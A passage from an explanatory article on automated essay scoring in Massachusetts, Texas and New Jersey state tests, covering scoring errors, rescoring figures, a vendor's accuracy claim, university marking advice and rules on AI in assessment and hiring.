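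If nobody had complained, the state might have recorded no errors. Its averages would not have revealed the fault, because even if all 1,400 essays had lost six points, the average over 750,000 essays would have fallen by only about 0.01 points. People recheck 10 per cent of the essays in grades 3 to 8. A random sample of that size would include about 140 of the faulty essays, or roughly one in every 500 checked. Ordinary disagreements between markers could easily hide them unless someone looked specifically for large gaps, such as a zero and a six for the same essay.

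The 1,400 essays are 0.19 per cent of the total. This figure leaves out every essay on which the system worked normally but gave a score that a careful reader would reject, so it is not the system's overall error rate.

### What kind of system was it?

The Massachusetts system was probably a scoring engine calibrated on human-scored essays, not a chatbot with a rubric in its prompt. According to the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, people first score thousands of student essays. The department then feeds these into the system and tests it on other human-scored essays. The Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Update on Automated Test Scoring* (2019) adds that a scoring engine must be calibrated separately for each test question.

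Neither document names the engine. Rhode Island uses the Massachusetts tests under licence, and the *2025 RICAS Technical Report* (Rhode Island Department of Education and Cognia, 2026) lists the state's engine as Project Essay Grade, the name of Ellis Page's program from 1966. Massachusetts may well use the same engine. The error is therefore weak evidence about how accurately a prompted language model marks, but useful evidence about how a fault can get past the checks.

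Texas and New Jersey also train their engines on human scores, and both say that they do not use generative AI. Texas officials say their program does not "learn" from one response to the next, which is also true of a language model, since its parameters don't change between requests. The more important difference is that Texas trains its engine on scored answers to the same questions the engine will mark, and can test it on other scored answers before any of its scores count.

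### How three states divide the work

| Test | First score | What people read |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts essays, grades 3–8 | Engine | 10 per cent, and any essay the engine cannot score |
| Massachusetts essays, grade 10 | Engine and a person | Every essay |
| Texas written answers in English | Engine | At least 25 per cent; unusual and low-confidence answers go to people |
| Texas written answers in Spanish | A person | Every answer |
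| New Jersey essays, from 2026 | Engine | Unusual and borderline essays; the contractor assumed 25 per cent of responses |

The Texas rules for scoring STAAR, the state's school test, come from the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023). Whenever a person scores an answer, that score replaces the engine's. The agency's own study, *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, found that the engine met the state's criteria on a random sample but did poorly on answers it scored with low confidence. This suggests that low-confidence answers are the right ones to route to people, but this routing can't catch answers that the engine scores wrongly with high confidence.

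New Jersey has moved away from human scoring over the past decade. *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests*, in Government Technology, reports that from about 2016 a person and an automated engine both scored each piece of writing, and a second person read it if the two scores differed widely. By 2025, an engine alone scored about 90 per cent of essays. The 25 per cent in the table is an assumption in the contractor's proposal for the new tests. The actual hand-scored share in 2026 may have been higher, because in July two state officials partly blamed late results on "extensive hand scoring" of essays (Schiff and Boczany, 2026, *2026 NJGPA-A and NJSLA-A Standard Setting*).

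Both states also recheck some essays by students who narrowly miss a threshold. Since December 2025, Texas has automatically rescored essays when a student is within one raw point of the next performance level, according to a Texas Education Agency bulletin (2026). The New Jersey Department of Education's *NJSLA-Adaptive and NJGPA-Adaptive Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* describes a narrower rule, under which another person reads the essay if the student is within two points of the pass mark and got the lowest possible score on both parts of the rubric.

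These rules direct human checks to cases where a small correction could change the result, but they can miss large errors. Suppose a Texas student should have just reached the next level, but an essay that deserves four points gets zero. The student is then at least four points short, too far below the level for an automatic check. The Texas rule also covers only students just below a level, so it won't find students who reached a level because of a grading error.

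### Rescoring in Texas

Texas school districts and parents can ask for a person to rescore an answer. Districts made 2,758 such requests for reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026). In 2026 the state raised more than 13,300 scores, equal to about a fifth of the number of requests. The state also points out that scores changed for less than 0.5 per cent of all written answers on the reading tests. Both figures are poor estimates of the error rate. The first is too high because districts pick answers whose scores look too low, and the second counts every answer that nobody rechecked as correctly scored.

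The engine had given 58 per cent of the scores that went up, and people had given the other 42 per cent, although people score only about a quarter of the answers. These figures alone don't show that people make more mistakes than the engine, because the answers people score include the unusual and borderline ones, which are harder. Comparing the two would also require the number of requests for each kind of score.

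The Dallas school district sent back 4,600 tests for rescoring in 2024, and about 44 per cent got higher scores. In 2025 it sent back 5,420, and 35 per cent got higher scores, according to The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). Some would probably have risen even if people had given the original scores, because two people often differ by a point and the district had chosen scores that seemed low. To measure how much of the problem comes from the engine, Texas could have people rescore a random sample of answers without knowing the first score or whether a person or the engine gave it.

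Leaving the checking to districts also means that students with similar grading errors can be treated differently. Dallas limited its requests because it had to pay $50 for each test whose score did not improve. Allison Matney of the Texas Center for School Accountability attributes the rise in requests to superintendents telling one another about the process, so students in districts that had not heard about it may have kept wrong scores while students elsewhere had theirs corrected. Rescoring can also affect a school's rating. The Texas Tribune reported that it raised the score of one Galveston middle school, which had received a D, by six points to 75 out of 100.

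### When "within one point" is easy

On 9 November 2026, CoGrader announced that its AI grader had scored 98.3 per cent of 1,764 Texas test answers within one point of the official score. The product marks practice work, and a teacher reviews each score. The grader appears to be a prompted language model, because EdTech Chronicle's *CoGrader’s Texas STAAR AI Grader Scores Essays Within One Point* (2026) describes the state's scoring guides as "in-context calibration material".

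This figure is much less impressive than it sounds, because Texas scores short answers from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 2. A program that gave every short answer a 1, without reading any, would always be within one point, while CoGrader was within one point 99.7 per cent of the time. The percentages for short answers, essays and the whole set imply that about 60 per cent of the answers were short.

Essays are scored from 0 to 5, and CoGrader came within one point of the official score on 96.0 per cent of them. That is a harder test, but still a loose one, because giving every essay a 3 would count as agreement whenever the official score was 2, 3 or 4. On a university's 100-point scale, few human markers would often come within one point of each other.

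Exact agreement is more informative. CoGrader matched the official score on 80.4 per cent of answers, and its study reports 63 to 75 per cent exact agreement between two trained human raters. But the answers came from the state's published scoring guides and training materials, which include examples educators chose because they clearly illustrate each score. Ordinary answers are probably harder to score. The company also used the scoring guides to calibrate the grader, and it did not say in its announcement whether it kept the test answers separate.

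### The case for wider use

Texas started using its scoring engine after redesigning the tests to include six to seven times as many written answers. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 the next year. The education agency estimates that scoring all essays by hand would take four to five times as many people and cost another $15 million to $20 million a year. With 3.2 million students taking the reading tests, that is about $5 to $6 per student. Whether that is worth paying depends partly on how many serious errors hand scoring would prevent, which the rescoring figures can't show.

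Hand scoring would also delay results, and schools need them early enough to plan teaching. Supporters add that human scoring is itself inconsistent. *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts* (2024), from Education Service Center Region 13 in Texas, describes a test in which the engine rescored answers from spring 2023 that only people had marked. The engine's scores matched a human score exactly at least as often as two people's scores matched each other. This is a good reason not to treat any single human score as the truth, but the engine's mistakes may be more systematic than people's.

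Some critics accept a large role for machines. One is Scott Marion of the Center for Assessment, an American consulting firm. In the New Jersey article, which Government Technology republished from Advance Local Media, he was comfortable with engines scoring about 80 per cent of writing, as long as people provided a backup. The president of New Jersey's largest teachers' union would prefer trained educators to do the scoring, and wants a person to recheck the writing of any student who fails.

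### The Cambridge-led advice

Universities face similar pressure to save time, but the project behind the three-university study recommends that a person always decide the final grade. Zhang (2026) summarises the project's June 2026 report in *AI与人*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. The report recommends using AI at most as a "second pair of eyes" to look for errors, check consistency and flag work when its mark differs greatly from the human one.

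The last of these uses needs care because the models' marks cluster in the middle. If the models followed the average pattern in that study, a rule that flagged gaps of more than 10 points would flag human marks above about 74 or below about 47, even if the human marker was right. A university could instead compare the machine's mark with the mark it usually gives to work that humans marked the same, and flag unusual differences.

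Many students told the researchers that they would feel cheated if they learned that AI had marked their work. Staff worried that relying on it too much would erode their professional judgement and take away the human side of university education. Better accuracy might not settle these objections. When the researchers shortened AI feedback to the length of human feedback, staff and students struggled to tell the two apart, but they thought less of the AI comments once they learned which ones they were.

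### Rules on marking and hiring

England's exam regulator, Ofqual, took a similar position in 2024, saying that using AI as the sole marker of a student's work would not comply with its rules. This does not rule out using AI to check human marking.

The European Union's AI Act, also from 2024, classes AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to evaluate learning outcomes or job candidates. Organisations that use such systems must have them overseen by people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest, so schools and employers should check the date in the current legal text.

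Several U.S. rules on automated hiring come from cities and states. In July 2023 New York City began enforcing a law that requires an independent bias audit before employers use certain automated hiring tools. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, or how highly it scores them. These gaps are unadjusted, so they do not show bias by themselves. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and requires them to tell people when they use it in hiring.

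Companies that sell hiring software may also be liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, an applicant alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. A federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that the case could proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers using its software. In May 2025 the judge allowed the age claims to go forward as a nationwide collective action, without deciding whether the tools had discriminated.
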